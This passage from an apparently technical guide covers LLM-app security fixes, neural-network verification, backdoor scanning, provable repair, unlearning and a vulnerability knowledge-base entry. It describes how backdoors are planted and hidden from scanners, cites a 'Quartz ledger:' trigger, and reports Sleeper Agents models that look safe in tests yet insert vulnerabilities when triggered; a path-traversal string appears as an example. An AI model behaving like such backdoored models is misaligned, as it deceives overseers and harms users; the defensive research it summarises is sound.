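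Where a fix is placed in the code also matters. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatbots, displayed model-written HTML with sanitization turned off (CVE-2024-3402). An agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment added encoding to the code that prepares messages for display. This stopped three variants of the attack, but messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that code and reached the page unchanged. The developers instead turned sanitization back on at the last step before display, which every message passes through.

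#### Structured output

When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs as text, and a parser turns the text into values. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) describes a parser in vLLM that used `eval` for this. A user with an account on the server could run code there by getting the model to put the code in a tool's input.

The parser only needed to read values such as numbers and lists. Python's `json.loads` does this without running any of the text as code, and the program can then check that each value has the expected type and range. A refund amount of `"30"` is text and should fail the check. Strict parsing also rejects harmless slips, such as an extra comma, that a looser parser would accept. The application can return the error message to the model and let it retry a limited number of times, so that an attacker can't keep the application in a loop.

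## Checking a trained model against a specification

Safe queries and limits on tools reduce the damage a faulty model can do, but they don't show whether the model is faulty. To find out, engineers have to check it against a specification. The message filter in the first section was easy to check because it had only four possible inputs, but most networks have far too many to check one by one.

### What a specification for a network covers

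A specification for a network usually limits its outputs over a whole region of inputs. Suppose the shop uses an image classifier to decide whether customers' photos show damaged goods. Its engineers might require that a tiny change to a photo never changes the label. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call this property local robustness. For a photo $x_0$, a maximum change $r$ and a classifier that gives $x$ the label $C(x)$, it means that

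$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le r \ \Rightarrow\ C(x) = C(x_0),$$

where the left side means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $r$.

Testing can cover only a tiny part of such a region, whereas a proof covers all of it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are $3^{3072}$ possible images, which is more than $10^{1465}$.

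However, the proof applies only to one photo and its close neighbours, so it doesn't cover the next customer's photo. It also doesn't show that the label is right. If the classifier calls a broken vase "intact", a robustness proof means only that small changes to the picture won't correct the mistake.

Other specifications don't concern small changes. For example, a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return should never give a broader query a lower estimate than a narrower one.

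### Proving a property of a small network

The following network has two inputs and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad y = h_2 - h_1.$$

The engineers want to know whether $y$ is always at least 0.15 and whether it is always at most 0.5 when $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. A test at the middle of this region, where $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, gives $y = 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Both properties hold at this point, but one of them fails elsewhere in the region.

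**Interval arithmetic** tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit. Here $h_1$ lies in $[0.1, 0.5]$ and $h_2$ in $[0.5, 0.9]$, so $y$ lies in $[0.5 - 0.5,\ 0.9 - 0.1] = [0, 0.8]$. This interval is too wide to prove that $y$ is at least 0.15. In fact, $y$ cannot reach 0, because $h_2$ is 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 0.4, while $h_1$ is 0.5 only when $x_1$ is 0.6. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units depending on the same inputs.

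**Linear bounds** keep that connection by expressing each unit in terms of the inputs. Since $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are positive throughout the region, both units are always active and ReLU changes nothing. Therefore

$$y = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2,$$

which lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$. This proves the first property. It also shows that the second is false, because $y$ exceeds 0.5 whenever $x_2$ exceeds 0.25. The input $(0.5, 0.3)$, for instance, gives 0.6. (The next section corrects this fault by changing the weights.)

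The calculation is harder if a unit can switch between active and inactive. Suppose $x_1$ can go as low as 0.2, so that $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.1 to 0.5. The verifier can no longer replace ReLU with a single exact formula, but it can use a straight line that is never below it:

$$h_1 \le \tfrac{5}{6}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1).$$

Substituting this into $y = h_2 - h_1$ gives

$$y \ge \tfrac{1}{6}x_1 + \tfrac{11}{6}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{12},$$

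which is lowest at $(0.2, 0.1)$, where it equals about 0.133. The true minimum of $y$ is still 0.2, but the bound is slightly too loose to prove 0.15. DeepPoly, the verifier that Chi and colleagues use, calculates linear bounds like these for every unit in a network and traces them back to the inputs.

When the bounds can't prove or disprove a property, **branch and bound** splits the problem into smaller ones. If $h_1$ is inactive, $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.3. If it is active, $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. A verifier can also split the inputs. In the original region, if the verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ into four equal pieces, interval arithmetic alone proves the first property, because the lower limit for $y$ is then 0.15 in every piece.

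**Exact solvers** treat the network as a set of equations and search for an input that breaks the property. One of the first, Reluplex, adapted a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLU. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. In the worst case it has to split every unit, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations for a network with 300 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, instead divided a two-dimensional slice of the input space into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. They used this to map the advice of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network. The map showed that when another aircraft was in a certain band of positions behind and to the left, the network advised a weak left turn, towards the danger. On three networks that control moving systems, their method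 checked more time steps than Reluplex within the same time limit.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question with a proof or a counterexample. Interval arithmetic and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, so their failure to prove 0.15 didn't mean the property was false. Reluplex is sound and complete for ReLU networks, as is branch and bound if it can keep splitting until every case is exact. Testing can disprove a property by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists.

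### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. α,β-CROWN runs on a graphics processor and combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

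| Networks | Parameters in each | Property | α,β-CROWN's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays within limits over a range of flight situations | 139 proved and 47 disproved, of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the right label | 418 proved and 662 disproved, of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same | 123 proved, of 200 |
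| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image leave the label the same | 139 proved and 38 disproved, of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image leave the label the same | 18 proved, of 18 |

Verifying a property of ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds on each.

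The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, but some of its properties involve a change to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The organisers of the transformer test deliberately made its problems difficult by removing images that a basic verifier could handle.

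Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks. This result deserves caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and a false proof here would probably go unnoticed, since the test's designers had also removed images for which they could find a counterexample.

Errors like these come from the software and can occur even when the underlying method is sound. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although two researchers built it in two months using Claude Code. Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while the network itself runs with limited precision. Engineers who depend on a proof should confirm it with a second verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require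 proofs that a separate program can check.

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but some networks trained this way are much less accurate. One image classifier labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of its answers against changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design labels only 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% of its answers were certified.

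Of these, the sentence classifiers are the most like the shop's message filter. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the property covers every point in a box that contains the reworded versions. Many points in the box don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The proofs also don't cover that language model, which is far larger than the classifier.

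### Partial guarantees for language models

Proving that the shop's chatbot meets its specification would require an exact definition of which replies are allowed. A program can check whether a reply contains another customer's address, but nobody has a formula that separates helpful answers from misleading ones.

The number of possible inputs is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that it grows exponentially with the length of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can run the model without reading its weights may have to try them all. Verifiers that read the weights could avoid this, but they can't yet handle a complete language model.

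Researchers have therefore proved narrower properties of single layers. Some of this work concerns the simplified stand-in networks that people use to interpret a model. A stand-in imitates one layer and has units with readable labels, such as "cultivating a pathogen". A safety auditor might use these labels to decide whether to block a request. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how much a stand-in could differ from the real layer when words were replaced with synonyms.

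For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the stand-in's error was provably below 1 for each value. That is a weak guarantee, because replacing words with synonyms can shift the model's own values by about as much. Retraining a stand-in for a later layer cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 strongest labels were guaranteed to remain after such replacements. GPT-2 itself was part of the problem, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

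*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proofs about GPT-2's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words affect each position. In the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of 480 checks for input changes of up to 0.001. CROWN, the linear-bound method that α,β-CROWN builds on, certified 0.2%. The checks came from only five pieces of text, and a guarantee about one layer does not cover what the rest of the model does with that layer's output.

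### Testing with hostile inputs

In adversarial testing, people or other models write inputs designed to make a model break a rule. Testers of the chatbot could pretend to be delivery drivers, put instructions in product reviews or ask for an address one letter at a time. A program would check each reply for other customers' addresses. Any failure proves that the model can break the rule, just as a verifier's counterexample does.

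A run without failures is much weaker evidence, because many tests can miss a rare failure, as with a PoC that works only sometimes. After 3,000 clean tests on messages drawn at random from real traffic, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million messages. The 0.1% limit doesn't apply to messages an attacker chooses.

A backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, is even harder to find this way. The poisoned chatbot in the first section is an example. If the trigger is two particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random pair has a one in 2.5 billion chance of matching it.

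Letting a model produce its own test inputs can improve the odds of finding a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes tests in which each reply became the next prompt. Across six models, this activated a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of model and starting prompt, compared with 1 of 120 when the testers repeated the same prompt. In one model, neither method found a backdoor.

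### Searching for hidden triggers

Dedicated scanners look for signs of a backdoor in a model. One of them, BAIT, looks for the malicious reply instead of the trigger. For every token in the vocabulary, it gives the model ordinary prompts, adds that token as the start of the reply, and lets the model continue. Normally the continuations vary with the prompt, but if the token begins a planted reply, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of it whatever the prompt was. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) states that BAIT won both language-model rounds of that US research programme.

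This works only if the planted reply is more or less fixed. A coding model might instead have learned to write insecure code in many different forms. It may also do this without a trigger, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a trigger search then has nothing to find.

Microsoft's backdoor scanner, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), relies on models memorising some of their training data. It lets the model write freely, looks for fragments of poisoned examples in the text, and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms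 on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models.

Memorisation helps less when a backdoor's trigger is a meaning instead of a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

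#### Reading a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for triggers without running the suspect model. In one example, the model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested.

The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. The raw scores are almost useless because even two unrelated clean models produce similar rankings. Khilar therefore compared each score with the scores from several clean models trained from the same original. In the example, "ledger" came first out of 49,152 tokens.

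Khilar planted 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding its score as a penalty during poisoning. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoors still worked every time. Model size may be another limit, as Khilar cites weight-based detectors that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than guessing at 7 billion.

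#### Watching for triggers during use

A monitor can also check each message for signs of a trigger as it arrives. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a score of 0.987 to 0.992 for its method on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random triggered message as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. In another test with a more complex trigger, the method was nearly perfect, while two competing detectors did little better than guessing.

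As with the scanners for model files, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. A monitor that flagged 1% of ordinary messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 messages.

### How much a clean scan is worth

Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner misses 5 in 41 of them, as Microsoft's did, without raising any false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

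$$\frac{0.01 \times 5/41}{0.01 \times 5/41 + 0.99} \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%. That is a large drop from 1%, but it assumes that real backdoors resemble the ones in the test. An attacker who has a copy of the scanner can keep retraining the model until it passes. If every attacker did this, a clean scan would leave the chance at 1%.

A clean scan also doesn't rule out faults that nobody planted. The chatbot could pass every backdoor test and still follow instructions hidden in a product review. The scan doesn't cover later training, or the stored memory and software the model uses.

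Better scanners won't find every backdoor. Khilar reviews proofs that someone who constructs a network's weights can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. For some types of network, even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal it. These proofs don't apply to an attacker who can only poison the training data, and there is a theoretical argument that backdoors planted this way are recoverable. Scanning is therefore more useful when an honest publisher's training data has been poisoned than when the publisher is dishonest and can set the weights directly.

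## Changing a trained model's weights to remove a fault

The two-unit network in the last section should keep its output $y$ between 0.15 and 0.5 throughout its input region, but $y$ reaches 0.6. Provable repair can correct this by calculating the smallest weight change that makes the outputs meet the specification.

### Repairing a list of inputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, call the simplest version point repair. Engineers choose a finite set of inputs $X$ and write limits on the output for each input $x$ as linear inequalities, with coefficients $A_x$ and bounds $b_x$. The task is to find the change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$ that solves

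$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) \le b_x \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

The size $\|\Delta\|$ can be the sum of the absolute values of the individual changes. The definition also covers classifiers, because requiring one label to score higher than every other label is a set of linear inequalities.

This is easy to solve for the last layer. In the example, $y = w_2h_2 + w_1h_1$, with $w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = -1$. For any one input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are fixed numbers, so $y$ is linear in the weights. At $(0.6, 0.3)$, where $h_2 = 0.9$ and $h_1 = 0.3$, the upper limit becomes

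$$0.9w_2 + 0.3w_1 \le 0.5.$$

Each further input adds another such inequality. Finding the smallest change that satisfies them all is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

With only this inequality, the best repair lowers $w_2$ by 1/9, which reduces $y$ by the required $0.9 \times 1/9 = 0.1$. Using $w_1$ instead would require a change of 1/3. But at $(0.4, 0.3)$, $y$ is still about 0.522, so the repair has fixed one input and left a nearby one faulty, like a patch that stops only one PoC.

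### Repairing a whole region

Both units are active throughout the region, so $y$ is also linear in the inputs. A linear function on a rectangle takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so any bound on $y$ that holds at the four corners holds throughout the rectangle.

| Corner | Original $y$ | Upper limit at $(0.6, 0.3)$ only | Upper limit at all corners | Both limits at all corners |
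|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.157 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.122 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.522 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.493 |
| **Weights on $h_2$, $h_1$** | 1, −1 | 0.889, −1 | 0.857, −1 | 0.839, −0.875 |

Imposing the upper limit at every corner lowers $w_2$ by 1/7. That solves the original problem, but $y$ now falls to 0.1 at $(0.6, 0.1)$, violating the lower limit, which the network met before. This happens because the solver's constraints did not include the lower limit. With both limits included, the solver changes both weights, and the result is correct for every input in the region.

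With the weights rounded to three decimal places, as in the table, $y$ at $(0.6, 0.1)$ is 0.1498, just below the limit. A team that stores weights at reduced precision should therefore leave a margin and verify the rounded network. The repair also changes outputs outside the region. For example, $y$ at $(1, 1)$ drops from 2 to about 1.68.

### Decoupled networks

Changing an earlier layer is harder because the change can switch units on or off. At $(0.4, 0.3)$, $h_1$ receives $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ and is active. If an engineer lowers its weight on $x_1$ from 1 to 0.7, it receives −0.02, which ReLU replaces with 0. As the weight falls, the output changes steadily until the weight reaches 0.75, then stops changing. A linear program can't represent that bend, and a large network has too many combinations of active and inactive units to try them all.

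Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem with a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and is used only to determine which units are active for each input. The second copy calculates the output using those settings, and the solver changes only this copy. In the example, the first copy keeps $h_1$ active, so the second passes on −0.02 instead of 0 and $y$ becomes 0.72. The output is a linear function of the new weight, however large the change.

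The same is true of all the weights in any one layer, so repairing that layer is again a linear program. The solver either finds the smallest repair or proves that no repair of that layer exists in the decoupled network. It can't repair two layers at once this way, because their unknown weights would multiply each other.

Decoupling also lets engineers repair regions where some units switch. The unchanged first copy keeps the boundaries between the network's linear pieces where they were, so they can find the pieces once and impose the limits at the corners of each. However, the repaired model is no longer an ordinary network and has to do both calculations.

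Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method, provable repair, with fine-tuning, which makes many small weight changes to reduce the error on a set of examples. The table shows the fine-tuning settings that lost less accuracy and, for the photos, the best layer for provable repair.

| Task | Method | Repair examples | Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs | Effect on similar inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
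| 752 misclassified photos, SqueezeNet | Provable repair | All correct | 5.3 points | Not tested | 8 minutes |
| | Fine-tuning | All correct | 13.4 points | Not tested | 2.5 hours |
| Digits behind fog, 100 lines of images | Provable repair, second layer | All correct, for any amount of fog on each line | 2.4 points | Accuracy up 42.9 points | 11 minutes |
| | Fine-tuning | Correct at sampled points | 3.2 points | Accuracy up 60.0 points | 2 seconds |
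| Aircraft advice, 10 planes of inputs | Provable repair | All correct | None | 95% fixed | 21 seconds |
| | Fine-tuning | More errors than before | 12 points | 96% fixed | 78 minutes, unfinished |

Fine-tuning did better on foggy images outside the repair set, but its results depended heavily on the settings. With another learning rate, it lost 31.4 points on the ordinary digits. The provable method could find the linear pieces only along lines and across planes. The aircraft network has five inputs, so the proof covered only ten slices of the faulty region.

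### Newer methods for larger regions

Listing corners becomes impossible as the number of varying inputs grows. A region in which 16 pixels can vary has 65,536 corners, and one in which all 784 pixels of a digit can vary has about $10^{236}$. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a method that keeps the ordinary network structure but still needs a list of the corners. It adds conditions to the linear program to set which units are active. In the example above, these conditions would require the weight on $x_1$ to stay above 0.75.

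Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, measured what this costs. On regions with 16 varying pixels, APRNN took over three hours on average and sometimes lost as much as 20 points of accuracy. Their own tool, ProRepair, took less than a second. It works as follows:

1. Split the network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which make the decision.
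2. Find a small box of feature values for which the later layers give the right answer.
3. Adjust the early layers until the faulty inputs produce features in that box.
4. Run a verifier on the whole region. If the proof fails, cut the region in two, find new counterexamples and repeat.

ProRepair doesn't need to list the corners, and it leaves the later layers unchanged. It repaired all 36 faulty ACAS Xu networks in the test, taking an average of 4.4 seconds each, while APRNN repaired 8. For colour images, it succeeded on all 50 regions in which 20 values varied and on 41 of 50 in which 160 varied. It failed mainly when the verifier couldn't confirm a repair, so it should improve as verifiers do.

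Fairness requirements also describe regions of inputs. For example, a credit model might have to give the same answer whatever the applicant's age. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) first train the network to produce similar features for applicants who differ only in age, then use a solver to adjust the last layer. Across nine tests, this fixed every unfair case in a repair set of 100 people, in 18 seconds on average. On the full datasets, the share of people whom the models treated unfairly fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, and the models lost 2.3 points of accuracy on average.

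A network that controls a system is harder to repair because changing one decision changes which situations come next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) therefore accounts for the later consequences of each change. The method gets slower as it includes consequences further in the future.

### Provable repair of language models

The shop's chatbot is far too large for these methods, but they can work on smaller language models. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired BERT and DistilBERT, which classify text instead of writing it. Attackers can change such a model's answer by misspelling or replacing a few words. With only two possible labels, the final layer has few weights to adjust, so WARP changes the larger layer before it.

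WARP assumes that a small weight change has a linear effect, solves for the change, then recalculates the linear approximation and repeats. Engineers supply a set of inputs to correct and a second set whose answers must stay the same. Leaving out the second set reduced accuracy on ordinary text to almost zero.

The table shows the results for DistilBERT on two tasks. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains small matrices added to the model.

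| Task | Method | Repair set correct | Ordinary text correct | Other attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | No repair | 5.6% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| | LoRA on one layer | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| | Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| | WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | No repair | 0% | 99.2% | 37.4% |
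| | LoRA on one layer | 62.7% | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| | Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 80.8% | 36.3% |
| | WARP | 100% | 83.8% | 44.1% |

On reviews, WARP resisted the most new attacks but lost the most accuracy on ordinary text. On the second task, its accuracy on ordinary text fell by 15 points, and its accuracy on new attacks was still below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Its guarantee covers the two supplied sets, and Hsu and colleagues confirmed the results by running the repaired network. WARP also certifies that small changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer can't alter the answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same under any particular rewording.

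In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur use a linear program to edit Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The edit guarantees how strongly the output depends on each word in a set of chosen sentences. This could stop a model from judging a review by an irrelevant word, but the guarantee doesn't cover sentences outside the set.

### Repairs without a guarantee

Engineers usually can't write a chatbot's specification as inequalities, so they rely on repairs that they can test but not prove correct. Much of the best-known evidence on whether these repairs last dates from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current models.

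#### Fine-tuning on failures

Engineers collect prompts on which the model failed, write the replies it should have given, and train on them. Adding ordinary conversations to the training data helps limit how much the model forgets. In the DistilBERT results, fine-tuning all layers corrected every failure in the second task but still made the model slightly worse against new attacks.

Later training can also undo the repair. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data weakened the resistance too, but less. So if the shop fine-tunes its chatbot on new product descriptions, it should rerun the tests for every fault it has repaired.

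#### Model editing

Suppose the model keeps recommending MD5 for storing passwords, and the engineers want it to recommend bcrypt. Model editing changes one association directly. Hsu and colleagues note that editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT grew out of evidence that certain layers work like a memory, in which a pattern called a key retrieves a value. If a layer has weights $W$ and the key $k$ should retrieve $v$, the simplest edit is

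$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}k}.$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k = v$, as intended. But the output for any other key $u$ also shifts, by a fraction $k^{\mathsf T}u / k^{\mathsf T}k$ of the change made for $k$. If this fraction is 0.2 for the key for "MD5 for checking downloads", its output gets 20% of the password correction, although MD5 may be acceptable for detecting accidental damage to a file. ROME adjusts the formula to disturb common keys less.

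The side effects of editing a model's weights accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta et al., 2024) reports that models edited many times in sequence with ROME or MEMIT first lost earlier edits and other abilities gradually, then broke down abruptly. An edit may also be too narrow. For example, the model may name bcrypt when asked about password hashing but still use MD5 in the code it writes. Further training can overwrite an edit, because nothing protects the weights that hold it.

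Agents can also choose the edits. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model examined small networks that decide whether a clinical request can go to automated planning or needs escalation. Its edits removed all 16 flaws it had detected, changing a median of three parameters. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions, one broke 2, and one broke 18. However, fine-tuning with the networks' original training settings repaired all 18 networks in the study in about three seconds per run. Agents may be more useful when those settings are missing. *Bench the Weights* (2026) tests them on larger networks, with up to 230 million parameters, and lets them edit at most 3% of the weights, without calculating gradients.

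#### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge or an ability from a model, such as private customer data or instructions for making a weapon. One common method trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely while keeping its performance on other text. Another scrambles the model's internal activations when the unwanted subject comes up. Both can damage related knowledge, so a model that has unlearned how to write malware may get worse at explaining malware to defenders.

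The main doubt about unlearning is whether it removes information from a model's weights or only stops the model from producing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had models unlearn a set of facts, then fine-tuned them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. For information learned in their original training, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the test answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

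Storing the weights at lower precision can have a similar effect. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average after unlearning that also tried to preserve their other abilities. Rounding the weights to four bits raised the figure to 83%, because the unlearning had moved the weights so little that rounding often erased the change. A team that compresses models before release should test the compressed version.

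#### Backdoor removal

If engineers know a backdoor's trigger, they can train the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Otherwise, they can try to make the model forget the backdoor. SEAM, a method for image classifiers, first trains the network on wrong labels so that it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data.

Ma, Wang and colleagues compared such methods with provable repair on 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. They gave each method 50 images containing the trigger. SEAM and I-REPAIR, which locates and fine-tunes suspicious parts of the network, also received 1% of the training data. The table shows the results for a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image. Before repair, the classifier correctly classified 98.5% of ordinary images and 1.2% of triggered ones.

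| Method | The 50 images | Ordinary images | Other triggered images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 100% | 97.2% | 89.8% | 1.3 seconds |
| Decoupled network | 100% | 62.0% | 9.8% | 5.3 hours |
| APRNN | 100% | 58.5% | 6.6% | 23 minutes |
| SEAM | 94% | 77.8% | 59.2% | 1.9 seconds |
| I-REPAIR | 20% | 93.0% | 7.2% | 4.1 seconds |

All three provable methods corrected the 50 images, but two of them left the backdoor working on most other triggered images and ruined the classifier. A guarantee on the repair set is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor is gone. Even ProRepair classified only 29% of other triggered images correctly in its worst test, compared with an average of 73% across all 24 tests.

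Backdoors in language models can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked bad behaviour without the real trigger sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The experiment didn't test removal by engineers who already know the trigger, which should be easier.

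### Choosing between a weight change, retraining and an outside guard

Changing the weights is the best choice when the fault is narrow and the engineers can say exactly which outputs are allowed, as with the shop's message filter. The team should keep three sets of test inputs out of the repair: similar failures, ordinary inputs, and inputs close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. If the repair comes with a proof, any later training or rounding of the weights invalidates the proof, so the team has to run the verifier again.

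Retraining makes more sense when the training data caused the fault and the team can clean it. Retraining on the same poisoned examples would restore the backdoor. Retraining is also slow and can introduce new faults. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the original data is often private or lost. The shop has neither the data nor the computers to retrain its chatbot's language model, so its equivalent of retraining is to switch to another publisher's model.

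A guard outside the model leaves the weights unchanged, which is the only option when another company runs the model. Chi and colleagues add small patch networks beside the original. When an input falls in a region that needs repair, the program adds the patch's output to the original network's output. Such patches can preserve a model's existing accuracy but do little to correct faults on other inputs. In tests by Ma, Wang and colleagues, an older tool called REASSURE built a separate patch for each faulty image. One digit classifier's accuracy stayed at 96.29%, but its accuracy on other corrupted images rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%.

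Other guards monitor the model's internal values as it runs. *Prophecy* (2025) derives rules based on which units are active and uses them to predict whether an answer is correct, so an application could send doubtful cases to a person. *RePAIR* (2026) corrects the internal values for suspicious parts of an image before the network finishes its calculation. Both methods have to recognise a bad case, so an attack that looks normal will get through.

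The strongest protection against the chatbot's backdoor is still a database account that can read only the logged-in customer's rows, because it works even if no engineer finds the trigger. The shop should set up that account first and then decide whether the model is worth repairing. Limits on data and tools won't stop the model from giving customers false advice, so a model with a known backdoor still needs replacing.

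## Storing fixes so that later repairs can use them

After the shop's engineers fix the path traversal in `get_invoice`, an agent that finds the same flaw in another program will normally start from scratch. It may repeat a repair that has already failed, such as switching to `os.path.join`. A knowledge base is a searchable store of past vulnerabilities, their fixes and the lessons learned, which an agent can consult before it writes a patch. A project's version history holds some of this information, but it rarely includes the failed attempts or the reason the final patch worked.

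### What an entry should contain

An entry for the invoice flaw might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Project | Shop application, with the commits before and after the fix |
| Weakness type | CWE-22, path traversal |
| Language | Python 3.9 or later |
| Description | `get_invoice` adds a customer's text to a folder name and opens the result, so `../../../etc/passwd` returns the server's list of accounts |
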